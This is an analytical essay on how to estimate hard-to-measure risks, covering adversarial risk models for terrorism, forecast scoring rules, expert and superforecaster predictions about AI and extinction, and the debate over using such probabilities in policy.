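The committee concluded in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) argued in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that experts using this method before 11 September 2001 would have multiplied several small probabilities and dismissed the attack as insignificant. This argument is less persuasive than the committee's other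 points, because any sufficiently detailed scenario has a tiny probability, including scenarios for reactor accidents, and analysts deal with this by adding up the probabilities of all the scenarios. The serious problem is that the assessment's probabilities stay the same when the defences change.

DHS (2008) rejected much of the criticism. It replied that its experts had considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities, and that one committee member had accepted that this was possible. It also pointed out that the committee's alternatives assumed that attackers knew which plan would do the most damage. DHS argued that terrorists were unlikely to be able to predict this, since the US government could not always do so with its own models. Analysts would need to know what terrorists *believed* each plan would achieve, and DHS thought no such data existed.

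DHS was right that an expert's probability can reflect an attacker's intelligence. But the expert has to imagine the attacker facing a particular set of defences, so the probability may no longer apply if a planner later uses it to test a new barrier.

### A two-target example

Say there is a 10% chance each year that a group attacks one of two railway stations. An attack would kill 100 people at Central or 80 at Northgate, and experts think the group would choose Central three times out of four. An event tree gives the expected number of deaths per year as

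0.1 × (0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 80) = 9.5.

Strong barriers at Central would cut the deaths from an attack there to 20. If the planner leaves the other numbers alone, the new total is

0.1 × (0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 80) = 3.5,

so the barriers seem to save six lives a year. Now suppose that the group can see the barriers and always chooses the station where it would kill more people. It would have attacked Central before, for an expected 10 deaths a year, and it now attacks Northgate, for an expected 8. The barriers save two lives a year, a third of the calculated benefit.

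The planner could instead spend the money on lighter barriers that halve the deaths at both stations.

| Plan | Expected deaths a year, with fixed choices | Expected deaths a year, if the group responds |
|---|---|---|
| No barriers | 9.5 | 10 |
| Strong barriers at Central | 3.5 | 8 |
| Light barriers at both | 4.75 | 5 |

If the group's choices are fixed, strong barriers at Central look best, but if the group responds to protection, the planner should protect both stations. Protection doesn't always move an attack to the other station, though. If the group cared only about Central and gave up when it saw the barriers, the barriers would save 10 lives a year, more than the event tree predicted.

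Keeping defences secret does not completely solve the problem, because attackers can learn other things. In an example from Brown and Cox, both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can save 900,000 of them by preparing only for the right plan, or 800,000 by preparing for both. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that it would not, and the attacker will then try A. Preparing for both plans therefore saves 576,000 lives on average, while preparing only for B, which looks sensible given the odds, saves 540,000.

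### What analysts can still estimate

These examples are evidence against using fixed probabilities, but attackers can still be analyzed quantitatively. The table above is a simple use of *game theory*, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose. The National Academies committee proposed a fuller version with three steps. The defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and picks the most damaging option, and the defender then limits the damage using the defenses already in place. Planning against the worst response is cautious, because the defender does better than the model predicted if the attacker is less competent or has a goal other than causing the most damage.

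CTC Sentinel reports that security agencies have used such models to help schedule vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, air marshals on international flights, and US Coast Guard boats. These cases are favourable because the planners know which sites they must protect and can revise the schedule often. The review warns that many of the models assume fully rational players with complete information, and that an analyst can precisely solve a game that does not match the real situation.

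Incident records also help, because the overall pattern is fairly regular even though individual choices can be hard to predict. Researchers found that the severity of terrorist attacks worldwide roughly follows a power law, as asteroid sizes do, and that this pattern lasted for 40 years despite large political changes. A study of nearly 400 groups found that larger and more experienced ones attacked more often but that their individual attacks were no deadlier. Researchers modelled attacks in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand by treating each one as temporarily raising the chance of another. Another study, of suicide attacks, found no clear sign of copying, so that model may not apply everywhere.

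This is good evidence that some aspects of human use can be quantified. It is most helpful for attacks that resemble past ones. The old pattern might not hold if a new weapon changed how many people a small group could kill.

Records of deterrence are harder to use. Brown and Cox point out that deterrence is irrelevant to safety analysis, because a threat cannot stop a pump from failing, but matters a great deal in security. When a threat works, however, the record shows only that nothing happened. Analysts can count the non-use of gas as a success for deterrence only if they first rule out the other explanations.

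For each of these models, analysts have to specify what the attackers want, which options they have thought of and have the resources for, what they believe each option would achieve, how much they would lose by failing, and what they can see of the defences. *Adversarial risk analysis* drops the assumption that each side knows how the other thinks, but analysts must still put probabilities on what the other side will do, a task that *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* calls the recurrent problem of decision analysis. *Intelligent adversary risk analysis* used invented data to demonstrate a defender–attacker–defender model on a bioterrorism problem. For a technology that nobody has built, there are no past incidents to provide data and perhaps no identifiable attackers to study, so experts would have to estimate most of the numbers.

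## What expert probability forecasts can and cannot show

When experts put a probability on an attack or an invention, people can check it later if the question gets a definite answer soon enough. Researchers have scored many forecasts this way, but hardly any were about catastrophes.

### How to score a forecast

The *Brier score* is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then

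Brier score = (p − o)².

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25 every time. The *logarithmic score* uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

log score = ln(p) if the event happened, and ln(1 − p) if it didn't.

The best possible log score is 0, and all others are negative.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a group of *superforecasters*, people selected for their accurate short-range predictions, had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% in 2022, and domain experts 8.6%.

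| | Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | −3.77 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | −2.45 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |

The experts did better than the superforecasters under both rules, and both groups did much worse than a 50% forecast would have. The rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If the superforecasters had said 0.01%, their Brier score would have worsened only from 0.95 to 1.00, but their log score would have dropped to −9.2. If they had said zero, their log score would have been minus infinity, and no number of later successes could have raised their average.

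Both rules are *proper*, which means that forecasters can expect the best score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose your credence in rain is q and you announce p. Your expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q.

One result can't show that 2.3% was a bad forecast, since events with that probability should happen about once in 43 tries. A fair test needs many forecasts. A person is *well calibrated* if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. But well-calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

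### Superforecasters

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political judgement, began collecting experts' forecasts in the 1980s. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that 284 experts had done only slightly better than chance on average, and worse than simple statistical rules. He had more success with volunteers in a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Most of the questions were about geopolitics and had answers within a year or so. The top 2% of forecasters each year were named superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, which would be unlikely if they had only been lucky.

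That is strong evidence of skill at short-range forecasting. But Tetlock's earlier experts did little better than chance when forecasting about five years ahead, and he doubted that forecasts much further ahead would be useful.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested longer-range forecasts in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology, climate or existential risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then joined mixed teams. In the last stage they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

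The organisers of the 2022 tournament could not reward participants for correctly predicting human extinction, so they paid for accuracy on short-range questions, for explanations that persuaded people, and for predicting what other participants would forecast. This last method is called *reciprocal scoring*. The hope is that someone who expects the others to think carefully will do best by working out the truth. The method did as well as ordinary scoring in a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies. It works less well if forecasters have an easier way to guess what others will say, and they can now use the tournament's published results to do so.

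"Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. The medians for the period up to 2100 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the discussion below it, and the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor considered later.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
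| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% (nuclear experts) | 0.074% |

The median AI expert thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Disagreement within each group was even larger. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more, while the lowest quarter gave estimates close to zero.

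People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. These hazards have little in common technically, so some of the variation in estimates probably reflects how fragile people think the world is in general. Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Their lower estimates might reflect better judgement, but people with common opinions also find it easier to guess what others think.

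Few participants changed their minds, despite four months of discussion and financial incentives to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if they were looking to confirm what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. One piece of evidence is that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The format may also have contributed. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled long waits for feedback and notes that were hard to follow. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth.

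The sample was also unusual. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common. According to one commenter, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

The wording of the question may matter more than either of these. When the organisers surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute suggested that the effect was probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, who either already had considered views or were used to probabilities. But nobody had tested this, and even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters.

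The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their views closer together, but they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

### What happened to the short-range forecasts

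By September 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasters had underestimated AI progress on three standard tests of language models, as well as at the Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual results on the three tests probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

The four AI results are good evidence that both groups, especially the superforecasters, underestimated how fast AI would improve, even though the results weren't independent. Anyone who misjudged the general pace of AI would get all four wrong. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

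But the forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000. Assuming that technology always moves faster than people think would therefore not have improved all these forecasts.

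Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because simple rules are hard to beat on questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and many of the questions were of these kinds. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule.

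The correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped the accuracy scores would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but for now nobody can use them to choose between 3% and 0.38%. With so few questions, the analysis could have missed a modest link, and the next batch of answers isn't due until 2030.

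The superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, but that does not mean they also underestimated the risk of extinction from AI. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked them to assume that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the extinction risk rose from 0.38% to only 1%. A mistake about the pace of AI could therefore explain part of their disagreement with the experts, but most of them also doubted that very capable AI would kill everyone, and the Olympiad result has little bearing on that doubt.

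### Later panels

Forecasts of AI progress can be quite good over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which the median forecaster expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The actual score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

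Longer forecasts have fared worse. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of 339 AI experts every month. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the panel said under 30% and another quarter over 81%. If the chance is the same each year, 60% by 2040 works out to about 6% a year. About a year after those results came out, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

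The panel returned to longer-range questions in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both groups also expected a larger effect on society than they had nine months earlier.

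The survey included a much nearer-term question about how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecasts from experts and superforecasters were both about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a new model, with more than seven months of 2026 left.

Forecast dates for AGI are hard to compare because they depend so much on how AGI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026) describes a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that could outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some gap makes sense, since employers don't adopt every machine that works, but 69 years is a lot. Asking the question differently, with the same definition,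 could move answers by another 10 to 15 years.

Two studies of biological risk dealt more directly with harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

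A forecaster who took the first study literally would have raised the estimate fivefold. But the test measures how well a model answers questions, and an epidemic would also require somebody to do the laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to forecast the results of a randomised trial of such work. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus, some with only the internet and some with AI models as well. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would succeed at all three. Only 5.2% (about four people) did, against 6.6% (about five) of those without it. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%. The superforecasters' median was 16%.

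Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory trial. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much newer ones would help. Before the trial, the middle half of the forecasters' estimates for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%, and what they had learned about the hazard brought their estimates closer together. Four months of argument in the 2022 tournament had not produced this kind of convergence.

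### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a general case against such estimates in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, before most of these results came out. They argue that a forecaster could try to convince a sceptic in three ways, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

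A forecaster could point to past cases, and people have proposed several reference classes for extinction from AI, including animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that choosing a reference class always involves judgement. Tetlock had pointed out that even an unprecedented event, Greece's possible exit from the euro, could be classed as a failed negotiation or a country leaving an international agreement. But Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far more unusual.

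A forecaster could also derive a probability from a theory. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes says he has a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect that night. He can give an exact number because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts, and he knows which busts are left. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is shaky, and a forecaster couldn't infer from the arrival date whether people could control AGI.

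That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament participants' explanations and found speculation about superintelligent AI that anyone might offer, with no quantitative model behind it. A forecaster's good record on other kinds of questions isn't a reason to trust these forecasts either. Having called many elections correctly, for example, is no evidence that someone can predict whether aliens will land within a year.

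This is a good argument, and the 2025 scores strengthen it because they didn't help in deciding whose long-range estimates to believe. But it doesn't show that the estimates are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they are, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set them aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for politics, but it isn't evidence of which way the estimates are wrong.

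### The two forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even a long record would fail to expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. Suppose two forecasters, F and G, work on different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G reports 1% even when the true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take on the order of a hundred million events for F to have a 95% chance of a better log score, and a trillion for a better Brier score.

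The numbers are so large because G's mistake is rare and cheap. Call G's minimum ε, which here is 0.01. The two forecasters behave differently on only a fraction ε of events. On those, G's log score is worse by about ε/4 on average, so over all events the average loss is

ε × ε/4 = 0.000025.

Luck gives individual scores a variance of about 0.1, so it moves the average over N events by about √(0.1/N). This shift falls to 0.000025 only when N reaches 160 million.

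But much of the difficulty comes from giving F and G different events. If they forecast the same events, luck affects both in nearly the same way and mostly cancels out, and a similar calculation gives about 100,000 events. If every event also has a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Larger errors take fewer events to detect. Suppose one person says 1% and another says one in a million for each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If the first person were right, the chance of that would have been only about 5%.

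Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of error undetectable. A tournament could test people on hundreds of unlikely events and show who overestimates their probability. But it couldn't include hundreds of events comparable to human extinction, so we would still have to ask whether skill at forecasting other unlikely events carries over to events like extinction.

A related worry is that unsure forecasters will report the top of their range because the log score penalizes a zero so severely. The score doesn't quite reward that. A forecaster torn evenly between 1% and one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. That is 5,000 times the lower figure, but it is odd to call it inflated when it is what the forecaster believes overall.

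### The replies

Blogger Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends putting numbers on events that happen only once. He first argues that percentages distinguish between unlikely events better than adverbs do. People are very unlikely to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but reaching Pluto is far more likely. Percentages also make disagreements visible, since two people who both call a danger "unlikely" may mean 20% and 0.1%.

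Alexander doesn't accept that giving a number means claiming more knowledge than you have. A forecast of 50% can rest on a lot of evidence or very little, just as someone can answer "no" to a question after a lot of study or very little. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask. This is right as a point about language, but people often repeat numbers without the evidence behind them, and a minister who hears "3%" may not think to ask for it.

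Alexander's best evidence is that some people, such as the Samotsvety team, forecast well. An oil trader will do better over the long run by using their estimates, such as a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, than by guessing. Together with Tetlock's results, this refutes the idea that probabilities for unique events are meaningless, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't hold that idea. They say they largely agree with Alexander in principle, and they favour forecasting AI milestones, where forecasters can build up a record. They object to using extinction estimates to make policy, and a good record on events like impeachments doesn't answer that objection.

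Molly Hickman, who worked on the 2022 tournament and later at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to them directly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). Her main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The combined Metaculus forecast of an invasion was 34% in mid-December and 45% in late January, then jumped to 70% on 11 February. Two days before that jump, Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The December and January forecasts would have scored worse than a forecast of 50%, but anyone following the changes could see the danger growing.

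Hickman also shows how numbers can help people who disagree about AI. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-assisted cyberattack. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the first estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers turn out to be inconsistent. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

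or 1 in 100,000, so the sceptic's estimate today should be at least ten times higher than the one stated. Hickman doesn't mention this, but it supports her case, because nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely". The arithmetic still can't tell us whether 1 in 100,000 is anywhere near the truth.

The hardest disagreement is about government. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans companies from openly releasing AI models, it should be able to give those companies, and everyone else, reasons they can examine. Alexander says that quoting a scientist's probability is like quoting what climatologists believe, because the listener can read the arguments behind it. That works for climate change, where most experts agree and have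 published their evidence, but it works badly when a quarter of AI experts say 12% or more and another quarter say 0.25% or less, since a government could pick whichever expert suited it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a bare probability isn't an adequate public reason. But the arguments behind it might be, and so might a result that anyone can inspect, like that of the laboratory trial. The same standard applies to people who oppose restrictions. Hickman observes that everyone in this debate relies on some view of what is likely, whether or not they state it as a number. Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Hickman asks by how much, and Narayanan and Kapoor have no reference class for estimating that either.

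## Why an unmeasured risk need not be a small one

People can end up ignoring a danger because nobody has a reliable probability for it. Some argue openly that there is little point in worrying about what a technology will do, since nobody can predict it. Others add up only the risks they can measure, which has much the same effect.

### "Nobody can predict this"

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen argues for pressing on with AI. He says that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes ahead, and that nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also suspects that long discussion makes people gloomier, because destruction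 is easier to describe than a working future society.

His best argument concerns the alternative. Someone who has no idea whether a plane can land safely should stay on the ground, but Cowen denies that there is any ground to stay on. Most living Americans have known only relative safety and slow technological change, and he expects that period to end whatever anyone does about AI. A country that held AI back would face an unpredictable future too, without AI's benefits and perhaps with China in the lead. (Cowen still supports work on making AI safe, and has funded some of it.)

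Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander also thought people would probably survive, since he put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, but he objected to inferring safety from uncertainty and tried three ways of repairing the argument.

Alexander argues that the starting probability depends on the reference class, so we can't assume it is very low just because things that could kill everyone hardly ever do. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human-like species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second list is shaky, since some of those species lived alongside each other for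 hundreds of thousands of years, but a forecaster still has to justify choosing one class over another.

If someone gives extinction a 1% chance because it is one of a hundred possible futures, the estimate depends on how finely they divide the possibilities. The same is true of a list of possible harms from a new technology. Alexander imagines an approaching alien starship, whose crew would seem less likely to kill us each time somebody thought of another peaceful reason for the visit. Several futures can also end the same way. If there are 100 equally likely futures and people die out in 20 of them, each of those 20 is unlikely, but the chance of extinction is 20%.

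People may treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it exists. Alexander compares this to early statements that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people, made before anyone had studied the question.

Alexander's own rule is to say 50% when totally uncertain, which has the same flaw as counting scenarios. "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes very little" can't each have a 50% chance, because at most one can be true. Uncertainty alone therefore justifies neither a 50% estimate of disaster nor an assumption of safety.

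Alexander's summary is also a little unfair to Cowen, who concluded that people should go ahead because standing still was impossible, not simply because all would be well. But his argument relies on forecasts that the old stability will end anyway, that AI will do considerably more good than harm, and that international cooperation will fail. If nobody can predict the effects of radical technological change, those forecasts are doubtful too. And even if no option is safe, some may be less dangerous than others.

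Two months later, in the EconTalk episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen argued that people worried about AI needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state. His argument, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, is about who should carry the burden of proof, not how large the danger is.

### Counting only what can be counted

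Hansson uses the term *tuxedo fallacy* for treating a decision as though it took place in a casino, where gamblers can know the odds, when it is more like entering a jungle full of unknown dangers. Analysts commit this fallacy when they proceed as if every possible outcome had a reasonably reliable probability. The temptation is understandable because managers and regulators want knowledge about risks to be as exact as possible, as Hansson notes in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005).

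Suppose good records show that hazard A kills about 100 people a year. Hazard B has never happened, but it would kill a million people, and specialists put its annual chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

| | Annual chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | Happens every year | About 100 | 100 |
| Hazard B, lowest estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
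| Hazard B, highest estimate | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Hazard B, left out | Treated as 0 | – | 0 |

A ministry that ranks hazards by measured deaths will record zero deaths for hazard B, though none of its specialists believes that figure. Even at their lowest estimate, B kills as many people on average as hazard A. Fifty years of records probably wouldn't expose the mistake, because A would have killed about 5,000 people and B most likely nobody. The chance that B doesn't happen in 50 years is 99.5% at the lowest estimate and still about 60% at the highest.

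The low end of the range matters, though. If B's annual chance could be as low as one in a billion, its expected toll could be one death in a thousand years, and leaving it out might do no harm. The specialists therefore need a reason for stopping at 1 in 10,000, and for many imagined disasters nobody has such a reason.

People can also overlook harm that has already happened. In an example adapted from Hansson, a chemical gives a fatal disease to 5 of every 1,000 people exposed to it. If the disease is otherwise almost unknown, five cases will stand out. If 10 people in 1,000 would have developed the disease anyway, doctors will see about 15 cases, which could be due to chance. If 100 would have developed it anyway, doctors will see about 105 cases, and nobody will notice the increase because chance alone moves the number by nine or so in either direction. The chemical kills five people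 in all three cases. Treating undetectable harm as acceptable is the *ostrich's fallacy*, one of ten common errors about risk that Hansson (2004) identified.

The *proof-seeking fallacy* is to argue that because there is no scientific proof that X is dangerous, nobody should act against X. Scientists have good reason to demand strong proof before they accept a result, because other research will build on it. They would usually rather miss a real effect than announce a false one. But in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), an aeroplane engine may have a serious defect, and the airline should delay the flight without waiting for proof, because a needless delay is much better than a crash. This case is easy because a delay does so little harm. People argue much more about chemicals, where a needless ban may deprive them of something useful.

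The *delay fallacy* is the argument that we should not decide now because we will know more if we wait. We will almost always know more later, so this reasoning would justify waiting forever. Meanwhile the problem may get worse, and research won't answer some questions for decades. It is a mistake to assume that waiting has no downside, but waiting can still be right, for example when a research council can study an organism before anyone makes it.

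Engineers have long prepared for dangers they can't measure. They commonly build bridges to carry two or three times the greatest load they expect, which helps against unforeseen accidents as well as heavy lorries. Hansson thinks such practices handle uncertainty better than probabilistic risk assessment does alone, though he considers the assessment useful.

### Ehrlich and the Club of Rome

A sceptic may reply that people have often predicted disaster and have usually been wrong. In the Future of Humanity Institute FAQ, Bostrom agrees that failed predictions do harm, because they make the public less willing to respond to warnings and make sensible research look silly. The FAQ gives the quite different predictions of Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome as possible examples of scientific overconfidence.

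Ehrlich, a biologist, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed millions of people that decade, not hundreds of millions, and the world's death rate fell. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Ehrlich's warning can't explain that growth, because farmers were already planting the new varieties when the book came out.

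The Club of Rome, a group of businesspeople, officials and scientists, sponsored *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The book used a computer model of population, food, industry, pollution and resources. It concluded that if existing trends continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, probably followed by a sudden decline in population and industry. It added that people could change the trends. One table showed oil lasting 20 years with growing consumption if only known reserves were counted, and 50 years if reserves turned out to be five times larger. Critics often say that the book predicted the end of oil by 1992, but that date comes from the known-reserves figure alone.

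Ehrlich made a definite forecast that failed. *The Limits to Growth* made a conditional one with a deadline of 2072, and its main prediction hasn't failed yet. Its model can be criticised on many grounds, including how little it allowed for rising prices and new technology. In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner found that 30 years of data had followed the model's standard run fairly well. This is only weak support, because the collapse in that run comes after the period the data cover.

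Ehrlich's failure is a good reason to trust him less, and to distrust forecasts that assume people won't adapt. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss someone else's warning about a different risk. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 new technologies are seriously dangerous, and scientists raise the alarm over 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones. They will raise 9 true alarms and 297 false ones. About 97% of alarms are then false, yet hearing one should still triple your credence in danger, from 1% to about 3%. If scientists raised the alarm just as often over harmless technologies as over dangerous ones, an alarm would not be evidence either way, and your credence should stay at 1% rather than fall to zero.

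Some warnings are correct even though no one has yet detected the harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on early ozone research, in which scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had observed it. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut chlorofluorocarbons, and people now tend to forget the warning because the worst of the harm was avoided.

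### Clean records and survivors

A long run without accidents can be as misleading as a long run of false alarms. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after nine successful missions, when the whole shuttle fleet had flown 24. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the clean record was little help in choosing between the two estimates. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

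Someone who counted only accidents would have missed other evidence. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals on earlier flights, and the night before the launch engineers warned that cold weather might make the seals fail.

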